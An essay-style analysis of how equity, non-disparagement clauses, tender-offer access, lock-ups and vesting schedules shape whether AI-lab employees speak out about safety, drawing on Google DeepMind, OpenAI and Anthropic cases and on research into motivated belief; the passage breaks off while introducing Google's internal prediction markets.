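On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some British staff at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, had contracts barring them from criticising Google even after they left. The Post based its report on one contract and interviews with two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). Many had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers.

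The dispute grew out of resignations over military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She stopped work the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, using up sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She formally resigned on 20 October and immediately began to criticise the company in interviews. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work that month, after which British colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same clause.

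If people had to look up the clause in their contracts, it cannot have frightened them much beforehand. It may have deterred more people in the weeks after Liguori made it famous than in all the years before. OpenAI's ban worked differently because every departing employee had to read it, with a deadline attached, when they were most likely to have something to say.

Liguori knew about the clause and spoke anyway. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her for her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". She was describing a fear of a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies. None of the coverage mentions a threat to her equity, and Google's shares are publicly traded.

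The clause had not stopped criticism inside the company. Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal. When she posted news articles in internal channels about Google's cloud contract with Israel, posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared, and she was told they broke a rule against aggressive language. A manager also refused her request to discuss the contract in a team meeting. Neither restriction involved equity or a non-disparagement clause.

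Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees, and a spokesperson said that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google had also recently rewritten its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave, but it did not change existing contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that staff want Google to remove the clause from those as well, so that they do not have to rely on an executive's statement.

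Their worry is reasonable, because a later management could change its mind about an assurance far more easily than it could restore a deleted clause. The assurance covers only former employees, and the new contracts drop only the part of the ban that continues after employment, so neither lets current staff criticise Google in public. Breese presents the assurance as a reversal that Liguori helped to force, whereas Google described it as its existing practice. If Google never meant to enforce the clause, staff could not have known that until they protested.

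One employee inferred the purpose of a clause that Google would not or could not enforce: "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's lawyers may instead have copied the wording from one contract to the next for years without anybody thinking about it, though the effect on a nervous engineer would be much the same.

Google could drop the ban on criticism and keep every confidentiality duty in place, so removing the clause would free staff to say less than some of the coverage implies. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, calls the clause an NDA. Without it, DeepMind researchers could argue publicly that the company was careless about risk, but they still could not publish the internal test results that might prove it, except where British whistleblowing law protects them.

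### What vested equity adds to a ban

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 | Google DeepMind, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff made the promise | On leaving | Usually on leaving, with severance | On being hired |
| What they got for it | Vested units they already held | New money | The job |
| Cost of refusing | All vested equity | The severance pay | The job offer |
| Main risk of speaking later | Loss of all vested equity | A lawsuit | A lawsuit |
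| Secret? | Yes | In some agreements | Not reported |

The DeepMind dispute shows that a ban on criticism can frighten employees into silence even when no vested equity is at stake. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few staff who chose to talk to reporters, but their fear of a lawsuit is easy to believe.

Equity makes the ban easier to enforce. To punish Liguori, Google would have to publicly sue a former employee over her views on war and persuade a judge to enforce a clause that Google has said it does not enforce. OpenAI would only have had to update a register of unit holders. In the formula above, this mostly raises *p*, the chance that the company acts at all.

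Companies can also use vested equity to get signatures from people who would otherwise have no reason to sign. Google asks for the promise when employees are hired, while they have no complaints and want the job. Severance persuades people who need the money. But someone who resigns in protest, with savings and another job lined up, can ignore a separation agreement unless the company is holding equity they already think of as theirs.

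The penalty for losing equity can also grow after an employee leaves, whereas an $80,000 severance payment stays the same. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Kokotajlo left and $500 billion in October 2025. If units rose in step with the company's value and no cap applied, a former employee who risked $2 million by speaking in 2024 would have risked about $12.5 million eighteen months later. The threat would have become stronger as the company became more powerful and its former employees' warnings more valuable.

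OpenAI's reversal doesn't isolate the effect of threatening vested equity. The company removed that threat within a few days and left its confidentiality rules in place, but it lifted the ban on criticism at the same time, at the height of a scandal when reporters were calling former staff. Some former staff did speak more openly afterwards, and the open letter that Kokotajlo signed came out within two weeks. The removal of the threat, the end of the ban or the press attention could each have led them to speak.

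## Tender offers, lock-ups and control over when staff can sell

OpenAI promised in May 2024 never to cancel vested units, but it still controlled every sale. A former employee with $2 million in units could not turn any of them into cash unless OpenAI let her sell in the next tender offer.

### From announcement to payment

A tender offer at a private AI company usually goes like this:

1. The company finds buyers, or approves some who approach it. Most are investors who want more stock than it is issuing.
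2. The company and the buyers agree on a price, often the one from the latest funding round.
3. The company decides who may sell, how long they must have held their stock, and the most each person can sell.
4. Eligible holders have a few weeks to accept the price or keep their stock. They cannot haggle.
5. If they offer more than the buyers want, the company's rules determine whose sales shrink.
6. The buyers pay, and the company records them as the new owners.

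Windows Central pointed out during the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers that start-ups commonly control how staff sell their shares before going public. This can keep a competitor from buying a stake.

Control over when staff can sell also leaves them dependent on the company. Suppose Ruth quits her private company with $600,000 of vested shares. She cannot sell them to a friend without the company's permission, and a bank will hesitate to lend against shares that it could not sell either. She may also owe tax on them. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, notes that staff at companies that stay private for years can face a tax bill on their stock before they can sell any to pay it. If Ruth then criticises the company and it leaves her out of the next sale, she has to wait for another sale or for a listing that may never come.

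Exclusion from a tender offer is a lighter penalty than forfeiture, and it can even leave an employee better off. OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled between its share sales of December 2024 and October 2025. If the stock price rose in step, an employee who was excluded from the first sale and sold the same number of shares in the second would have received about three times as much. But she could not have known that in advance, and she might have needed the money sooner.

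The threat is therefore strongest for people who have few other savings or who expect the stock to fall. A researcher who thinks the company is heading for a disaster may well expect the stock to fall, since a disaster would probably sink the share price. She has an unusually strong reason to sell before she speaks up.

### OpenAI's sales

OpenAI completed at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, and its employees received more than $9 billion from them, according to figures from The Information cited by Wilson. Staff could not count on when sales would happen. One sale they had expected in 2023 was still pending when the board dismissed Sam Altman that November, and three former employees told The Information that they no longer expected it to happen or thought the price would drop. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported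 that the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI used access to sales as a threat is in the revised exit papers described earlier. Vox quoted OpenAI's warning in them that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI also described signing as "required by company policy", so the man who received the papers had no reason to think that it was singling him out.

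OpenAI's general rules for earlier share sales also made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). In June 2024, a few weeks after the scandal over the exit papers, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would now participate equally.

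These rules discouraged dissent less directly than the threat in the exit papers did. A rule that favours current staff costs people who leave quietly as much as those who criticise the company. It could still deter someone from resigning in protest, or from speaking up if she expected to be fired for it. The power to exclude individuals from a sale is more dangerous to a critic, because the company can use it after reading what she wrote. The 2024 reports describe the threat and the unequal rules, but no case in which OpenAI actually excluded a critic.

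The first big sale under the new policy came that December, when SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of staff stock at $210 a share. About 400 current and former employees qualified under the two-year rule, and each could sell up to $10 million.

Goldman reported that current employees would have priority if holders tried to sell more stock than there were buyers for. This could happen because eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell, $400 million more than buyers would take. Current employees were sure of being able to sell their full $10 million each, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. At worst, someone who had resigned could therefore have received $8 million less than a current employee with identical holdings. If enough people chose to keep their stock, everyone could sell up to the same limit.

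OpenAI had dropped its penalty for joining a competitor, though. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, could apparently have sold any OpenAI stock they still owned.

OpenAI held a much larger sale in October 2025. More than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, and about 75 of them sold the new maximum of $30 million each, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The others averaged a little over $8 million each.

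The sale valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. Fortune (2025) had reported that figure for the planned sale in August, and Allocations, an investment platform, later attributed it to Reuters and others. Some accounts mention the sale alongside a valuation of $852 billion, which comes from a funding round that OpenAI closed months later.

Two summaries of the Journal's story give different reasons for the higher limit. The Decoder says investors asked for it. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* says the old limit had frustrated top researchers and engineers who were eligible to sell more. Both are plausible, since investors who wanted to buy more shares and employees who wanted to sell more would both have wanted a higher limit. Some employees who reached the new limit moved leftover shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that set money aside for charity.

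Most of OpenAI's staff took no part in either sale. The company had more than 2,000 employees at the time of the SoftBank sale, and only about 400 people were eligible, some of them former staff, so at least four in five employees could sell nothing. The October sale was the first chance to sell for many who had joined after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, but anyone whose grant dated from 2024 still could not. A newcomer with doubts about the company could see colleagues becoming rich and knew roughly how long she would have to stay on good terms with it before she could sell too.

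### Anthropic's sales and its listing

Anthropic, the younger company, had held fewer sales. Wilson reports a first buyback in May 2025 and another sale early in 2026, which closed in April at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July, trades between private investors implied a value of $1.2 trillion, but almost nobody would sell. The November listing priced the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anyone who sold in April had missed a large gain, and their colleagues probably noticed.

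Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. Existing stockholders were selling about 23.6 million of these, or 2.4 per cent, and the money from the rest went to the company. Staff who wanted to sell mostly had to do so on the open market, when their lock-ups allowed.

Before the listing, Anthropic reportedly considered a lock-up longer than the customary 180 days, as The Standard relayed. It settled on a staged one. These are the dates and maximum amounts that MarketWatch took from the final prospectus:

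| When | Shares that become saleable |
|---|---|
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| About every two weeks after each later earnings report | The rest, over about a year |

The first release was for directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, but not the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports, citing an amended filing, that this release could not exceed 10 per cent of the group's locked-up holdings. The releases from December to February include Class N stock, which Anthropic says is mostly held by business partners, so staff will not be the only sellers.

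*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that each employee could sell up to 10 per cent of their holding on the first day and another 35 per cent after the 2026 results. The 35 per cent figure is consistent with the prospectus. If 315 million shares were 10 per cent of the group's holdings, another 35 per cent would be about 1.1 billion, and the rest of the 1.7 billion shares released could belong to other holders.

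An employee with $2 million of vested stock at the offer price could sell $200,000 worth in November and, if the price held, another $700,000 worth once the results were out. She would have to wait until later in 2027 to sell the other $1.1 million. But the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, while nine-tenths of her stake was still locked up.

She still gained a good deal of independence from the company. Before the listing, Anthropic decided whether to hold a sale. Afterwards, she could look up the next date she could sell in a public document, and Anthropic no longer chose the buyers or the price. The same first-day terms covered former employees, so a colleague who resigned and wrote a furious essay about the company's safety testing could sell her vested stock without an invitation.

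Some discretion over who can sell remains after a company goes public. For instance, the banks that run the offering can usually release particular holders from the lock-up early, and could do so for a friend of the company and not for a critic. But the critic could still sell when the lock-up was originally due to end, which leaves her much better off than Ruth at a private company.

### Inside information and preset trading plans

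Staff still cannot sell whenever they like after a lock-up ends. Cooley's model prospectus makes their sales subject to the company's insider-trading policy as well as the lock-up. US law bars insiders from trading on important information that the public does not have, so most listed companies let ordinary employees sell only in set periods after earnings reports, when the public has learned what employees know about the finances.

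An AI company's secrets about its models could matter to investors as much as its financial secrets. Suppose Ruth works at a listed AI company and learns that its next model failed a safety test badly enough to delay the launch. If investors would care, she cannot lawfully sell her shares until the news is public, and her NDA forbids her to make it public. Resigning would not help, because she would still know. The employees with the most serious warnings may therefore be the ones who cannot sell shares to support themselves while they speak out.

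A preset trading plan, known in the United States as a 10b5-1 plan after the rule that allows it, lets an employee sell shares even if she has since learned important inside information. She sets the dates, amounts and prices of future sales at a time when she has no such information, and her broker carries out the plan after a cooling-off period.

Such plans are mostly for senior executives and some finance and legal staff. According to a summary by AskFuzz, The Information reported in 2026 that Anthropic was considering requiring all its employees to use them. It was unclear whether the company had made a final decision.

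A compulsory plan would keep paying a potential critic after she learned about the failed test, and if she later spoke out, it would help her show that she had not sold because of what she knew. But it would pay her on a schedule, so if she decided in March to resign and speak, most of her sales might not be due until the autumn. How much this mattered would depend on whether she could change or cancel the plan, and on what happened to it when she left.

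### What people may say around an offering

US law also limits what a company may say about shares it is preparing to sell, so that it cannot promote them before investors have a prospectus to check. This explains the stiff wording of the notice reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Anthropic Confidentially Submits Draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). Anthropic announced in June that it had filed for a listing, said it had not set the price or number of shares, and cited Rule 135, which permits brief notices of this kind.

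These limits are aimed at promotion. An employee who writes that her company neglects safety is not offering anyone shares, so the rules give her little reason to keep quiet, but she may not know that. Lawyers preparing a listing often tell all staff to leave public statements to the communications team, because they do not want to judge each post. A nervous engineer could easily mistake this instruction for a legal ban on criticism, especially with a large sale only weeks away.

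### Waiting for a sale and living on the proceeds

Access to sales could either discourage or encourage dissent. An employee waiting for a sale may hold back a complaint until she has the money, or drop it if there is always another sale about a year away. Once she has sold, though, she can better afford to lose her job.

By this second argument, Anthropic's listing should have freed many employees to speak out. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, held more than $10 million each. If those holdings had vested, selling 10 per cent on the first day would have given each of them over $1 million before tax, a financial cushion few whistleblowers in any industry have had.

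Wilson, writing for personnel managers, presents share sales as a way to keep staff, because people resent holding shares they cannot sell. An employee who can sell a few every year has less reason to leave. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* that Dario Amodei worried sudden wealth could distract employees from Anthropic's safety mission.

A burst of criticism just after a sale would fit both arguments, so it would not tell them apart. Other patterns would be more useful:

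| | If waiting keeps people quiet | If cash frees people to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Before a sale | Departures and criticism fall below their usual level | No change |
| After a sale | A brief catch-up, then back to normal | A rise that lasts |
| Colleagues not yet allowed to sell | Stay quiet until their own turn | No rise |
| People who sold more | No more critical than people who sold less | More critical, at least up to the point where they feel secure |

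Both effects could be real. If so, criticism would fall before a sale, then rise afterward and stay high. A rise in departures alone would not be evidence for either effect on speech, because employees who have made enough money from a sale may retire.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Individual cases are easy to find but hard to interpret. In April 2025, four months after the SoftBank sale, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief against the company's position in Elon Musk's lawsuit over its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025). Some of them may have felt safer because they had sold stock in December. But the lawsuit's timetable explains the date just as well, and any who still held OpenAI stock were risking their chance to sell in the next sale. If the argument about waiting were right, they would have stayed silent until they had sold.

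OpenAI's two-year rule offers a better test of whether cash makes employees more willing to speak out. In October 2025, employees with grants from September 2023 could sell, but those with grants from November 2023 could not. The two groups had joined at nearly the same time and were presumably similar in most ways. If cash does have this effect, the first group should have become more outspoken than the second.

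Public criticism is rare, so a study would need a large sample to detect a change in it. Suppose 1 per cent of employees criticise their company publicly in a normal year, and being able to sell doubles this to 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a researcher would need about 2,300 people in each group. The October sale had just over 600 sellers, and only a fraction of them could have had grants from the weeks around the cut-off. Anthropic has enough staff, but its first-day release covered current and former employees at once, so the comparison group would be mainly recent hires with nothing vested.

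An anonymous survey could use far fewer people, because many more employees keep a concern to themselves than publish it. If 30 per cent of those who could not sell were holding back a concern, against 20 per cent of those who could, about 290 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The survey would also have to ask how much stock each person had sold, and employees who fear their employer might not want to put that in writing.

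## Unvested equity and what it costs to speak

An ordinary vesting schedule can make dissent expensive even if a company deletes every clause about criticism and lets all its shareholders sell on equal terms. An engineer who resigns over a skipped safety test, or whose manager fires her for complaining about it, loses her unvested shares, just as she would if she resigned for any other reason.

Employers can fairly argue that unvested shares are pay for work the employee hasn't done yet, and that people don't expect a salary to continue after they leave. The 1,800 shares that Ruth stood to lose in month 30 were her stock pay for the next eighteen months. If another company offered her an equally good package, she would seem to lose nothing.

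That defence is weaker when the share price has risen. Ruth's company set the size of her grant when a share was worth $100, so that 100 shares a month would be worth $10,000. At the tender price of $250, they are worth $25,000. A new employer would usually base its offer on its own current share price, so a grant as generous as her original one would replace only $180,000 of the $450,000 she gave up. The other $270,000 comes from the rise in the share price since she joined.

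A competitor that badly wants her might offer enough stock to cover the whole loss, but a university or a campaign group could rarely afford to. An employee who leaves for a rival lab therefore tends to lose less from forfeiting unvested equity than one who leaves to criticise the industry.

### Cliffs, refresh grants and retention awards

A cliff is hardest on new staff, because each month before it adds to the work that a dismissal would leave unpaid in stock.

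Accounts differ on how long OpenAI's vesting cliff was when the company dropped it in December 2025. Walker describes a one-year wait for the first quarter of a grant. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already cut the wait from twelve months to six that April, so the December decision removed a six-month cliff. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, gives the same dates. Both relied on a Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed people, but that story is more specific than Walker's account and probably right. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly made a similar change that summer.

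Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, reportedly told staff that the change should let new employees take risks without fearing they would be fired before their first equity vested. She in effect conceded that a vesting cliff makes people cautious. She presumably meant the risks of ambitious projects, but telling a manager that a launch is unsafe is also a risk.

When OpenAI dropped its six-month vesting cliff, it removed only a small part of the financial penalty for being dismissed. Suppose a new employee has a $2 million grant that vests monthly over four years, and OpenAI dismisses her after five months. She keeps about $208,000, which she would have lost under the cliff, but she still loses the other $1.79 million.

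Much of longer-serving employees' unvested stock comes from refresh grants, which are further awards to existing staff, often yearly, each with its own vesting schedule. The table shows how many unvested shares Ruth would have if her company gave her another 2,400 at the end of every year, each grant vesting over four years.

| Time since joining | Unvested, first grant only | Unvested, with refresh grants |
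|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| 2 years | 2,400 | 6,600 |
| 3 years | 1,200 | 6,600 |
| 4 years | 0 | 6,000 |

If Ruth had only her first grant, she could leave after four years without losing any stock, but with refresh grants she always has some unvested stock to lose. (Many companies set these grants in dollars, so if the share price rose, each new grant would contain fewer shares than in this example.) Competition for researchers gives AI companies a reason to keep granting stock, and Nusca reports that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025.

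Managers can also use refresh grants to penalize a critic less visibly than by firing her. They can give her a smaller grant, or none, and say the decision was based on her performance.

A retention award is a one-off grant for staying until a given date, and it may vest all at once. If Ruth has a $1 million award that vests after two years, resigning at the end of month 23 costs her all of it. If it vested monthly, she would lose about $42,000. A company that makes such awards during a scandal raises the cost of leaving when its staff have the most reason to consider it.

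### Jacob Coxon's decision

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that staff had to stay six months before any stock vested, so he left with none. On that schedule, his first shares would have vested around early November, shortly before Anthropic's listing on the 19th.

Coxon's resignation post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. He told Mills that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", in answer to sceptics who have long suspected that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful.

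The headline on that interview says he gave up his equity, which slightly overstates it, because none of his shares had vested. If he had stayed for four years, he would have received the whole grant. Keeping quiet for two more months would have earned him about an eighth of it, if Anthropic's stock vests evenly over four years. On a hypothetical $2 million grant, that would be $250,000 for waiting eight or nine weeks. Many people with the same worries would have waited, and outsiders would never have known that the cliff had delayed them.

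A better objection to Coxon's account is that he still held OpenAI equity, so he had no stake in Anthropic's success but could gain if its main rival did well. But he attacked OpenAI in the same terms. A sceptic could reply that describing AI as nearly superhuman advertises the whole industry, including OpenAI. However, his posts also won the support of Senator Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to pause AI development, and a pause would probably lower OpenAI's value more than the publicity would raise it.

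His OpenAI stake also gave him something to lose when he criticised the company, because OpenAI had not gone public and still controlled when he could sell. However, he had spent three years at the two companies, nearly all of it at OpenAI, and may have built up enough vested stock there to make an Anthropic grant easier to give up.

Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. One would expect this contrast if vesting delays critics, but also if people need a few years inside a company to lose faith in it.

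### The expected cost of speaking

The earlier formula for refusing OpenAI's exit papers dealt only with forfeiture. An employee deciding whether to criticise her company may face several possible losses at once, and a rough expected cost is

*f* × *V* + *x* × *L* + *d* × *U* + *H*

where

- *f* is the chance that the company cancels her vested equity for good, and *V* is what that equity is worth;
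- *x* is the chance that the company shuts her out of the next sale, and *L* is what she loses by not selling then;
- *d* is the chance that the company dismisses her, and *U* is the value of her unvested equity;
- *H* is the fall in the value of her holding that her own criticism causes.

The sum counts some losses twice, because a company that has cancelled her vested shares cannot also keep her from selling them. The error is small when these losses are unlikely. If she resigns to speak, she is certain to lose her unvested equity, so *d* becomes 1.

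In this example, Ruth is four years into her job at a company that has never gone public, and she has received the refresh grants in the table above. Each share is worth $1,000, so her 6,000 unvested shares are worth $6 million. She sold some stock in earlier tender offers and has 4,000 vested shares left, worth $4 million.

She had planned to sell 2,000 shares in the next tender offer. If the company shuts her out, she expects the shares to lose a quarter of their value before she gets another chance to sell, which makes *L* $500,000. She puts the chance of being shut out at 20 per cent, and thinks public criticism would lower the share price by 1 per cent. All these numbers are invented.

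| What Ruth does | Forfeiture | Exclusion from sale | Unvested shares | Fall in price | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains to her manager, 5% risk of dismissal | 0 | 0 | $0.3m | 0 | $0.3m |
| Criticises publicly and stays, 25% risk of dismissal | 0 | $0.1m | $1.5m | $0.1m | $1.7m |
| The same, with a 30% risk of forfeiture | $1.2m | $0.1m | $1.5m | $0.1m | $2.9m |
| Criticises publicly and stays, 60% risk of dismissal | 0 | $0.1m | $3.6m | $0.1m | $3.8m |
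| Resigns and criticises | 0 | $0.1m | $6m | under $0.1m | $6.1m |
| Resigns and criticises, and the company enforces a forfeiture clause | $4m | 0 | $6m | 0 | $10m |

A 25 per cent risk of dismissal costs Ruth an expected $1.5 million, while resigning costs her the full $6 million. If she cared only about money, she should criticise the company without resigning. Yet Kokotajlo, Liguori and Coxon all resigned. They may have thought it wrong to continue the work, or wanted to say things that no employer would tolerate from current staff. If Ruth is sure that the company will dismiss her for what she says, she can expect to lose the same $6 million whether or not she resigns first.

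An enforced forfeiture clause adds $4 million to Ruth's potential loss, but she would have to put the chance of forfeiture above 37.5 per cent before it worried her more than a 25 per cent risk of dismissal. Anyone who believes OpenAI's 2024 promise never to cancel vested units can set *f*, the chance of forfeiture, at zero. The promise did not cover unvested units, which are the larger part of Ruth's stake and would be nearly all of a recent hire's.

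The $6 million also overstates her loss if she can find other well-paid work. Suppose a company that doesn't mind her views offers her $2.5 million in stock over the same period. Resigning would then cost her a net $3.5 million, and a 25 per cent risk of dismissal would have an expected cost of $875,000. People with the best alternatives risk the least money by speaking out, at least until their criticism starts to put other employers off.

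### The January 2026 dismissal

Ruth's estimate of *d* matters more than any other number in the table, and she has little to base it on. She can see that the company dismissed somebody, but she often can't tell why.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. She had criticised a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised child-safety concerns and was dismissed within weeks of her objections.

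OpenAI says Beiermeister sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had been on a leave of absence before OpenAI dismissed her, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

The timing of the dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation, even though it looks suspicious, because it would be much the same whether or not the company was retaliating. Objecting to risky launches is a large part of a policy executive's job. If she raises a serious objection every two months, a dismissal for any reason will fall within two months of one.

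Better evidence would be the original complaint, any investigation notes and the messages managers sent each other before deciding. The company has these records and a legitimate reason not to publish them, since they could expose the colleague who complained. Keeping them secret would also protect a false accusation. Other staff may know more, but they could lose their own unvested shares if they speak.

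Both accounts could be partly true. A company might receive a genuine complaint and pursue it harder because its managers already found the executive tiresome. To prove retaliation, she would have to show that her objections influenced the decision, perhaps by finding someone who faced a similar complaint, had never criticised a product and kept their job. Few employees could find such a person without suing. Even then she might lose. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a risky product can be lawful.

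Nine months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. Korbak said it had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that all three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

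The two sides may be describing the same act. An employee who gives information to an outside safety group may be breaking a confidentiality rule, doing useful safety work, or both. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good reason to guard. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told his followers that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

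The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because the colleagues cannot check. If the news led Ruth to raise her estimate of *d* from 10 to 25 per cent, her expected cost of speaking would rise by $900,000, even if nobody had threatened her.

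### What the formula leaves out

A 25 per cent chance of losing $6 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1.5 million, but most people would find the gamble worse. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. On that assumption, if Ruth has $1 million in savings besides her $10 million of equity, the risk is as bad for her as a certain loss of nearly $2 million. It would be even worse for someone whose unvested shares were almost everything she had.

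Some of the other risks of speaking out have little to do with equity. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. If her children are at school there, that deadline could frighten her more than the loss of stock. Speaking out could also make it harder to find her next job, because only a few companies build frontier models, and a hiring manager at one may hesitate to hire somebody who publicly criticised another.

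Managers can also punish Ruth without firing her. If the company withholds her next refresh grant, she misses out on 2,400 shares, worth $2.4 million at the current price. This would be even harder to challenge than a dismissal, because she had no right to the grant.

Conscience can outweigh the money at stake. Someone who thinks a launch could get people killed may find it painful to say nothing. The formula doesn't include that distress, but it gives a rough idea of how strong it would have to be. With Ruth's numbers, she would criticise the company from inside if having spoken were worth more than $1.7 million to her, and resign to do it only if that were worth more than $6.1 million. How much she valued speaking would depend on how dangerous she thought the launch was and whether she expected anyone to listen.

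## How a stake in the company's value can shape belief

Ruth's $10 million of equity may affect how dangerous she thinks the launch is. A delay would probably lower the equity's value, which gives her a reason to hope that the model is safe.

Suppose a survey found that employees with large stakes trust their company's safety work more than outside experts do. The money might have changed their beliefs, or they might have joined the company and stayed because they already trusted it. Some might also have doubts that they hide from colleagues whose wealth depends on the same share price. Replacing equity with cash pay would not change the trust that employees had before they joined.

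### Judging evidence with a side to defend

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned students to play one side and gave everyone the same case papers. Each student predicted how much a real judge, given the same papers, had awarded. Accurate predictions earned a bonus, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The students then negotiated in pairs for small sums of real money, and both sides paid legal costs until they settled.

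When students knew their role before reading the case papers, those playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $7,000, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen while they read. An engineer who already owns company stock when she reads a safety report is like the students who knew their role in advance.

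Telling students about the bias did little to correct their own predictions. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Only 4 per cent of pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of pairs who did not.

The students had a side to argue and money that depended on it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions, who were randomly assigned a side but had no money depending on it. Debaters became more confident in their assigned position and shifted their beliefs about related facts towards it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

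An employee does something similar when she recruits a candidate or defends her job to a sceptical friend. She would do this even if she were paid only a salary, so some of the apparent influence of equity may come from working at the company.

Experiments that isolate the effect of a financial stake disagree about whether it shapes belief. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, asked people to forecast prices from charts after telling some that they would earn more if the price was high and others that they would earn more if it was low. Those who stood to gain from high prices forecast higher ones. But Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, gave participants a financial interest in one of two possibilities, then showed them evidence about which was true. They weighed good and bad news about equally. I put more weight on the effect of taking a side than on the effect of only owning something,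 though an AI company's staff usually do both, and they do so for years, much longer than these experiments lasted.

### What Google's staff bet on

Google's internal prediction markets gave researchers a rare chance to compare employees' beliefs with what happened. From 2005, staff traded contracts that paid out if a stated event occurred, such as a product launching on time. They traded in play money, which they could exchange for raffle tickets. The price of a contract works as a forecast. If contracts on good news trade at 70 per cent of their payout, but the good news arrives only 55 per cent of the time, the traders are too optimistic.

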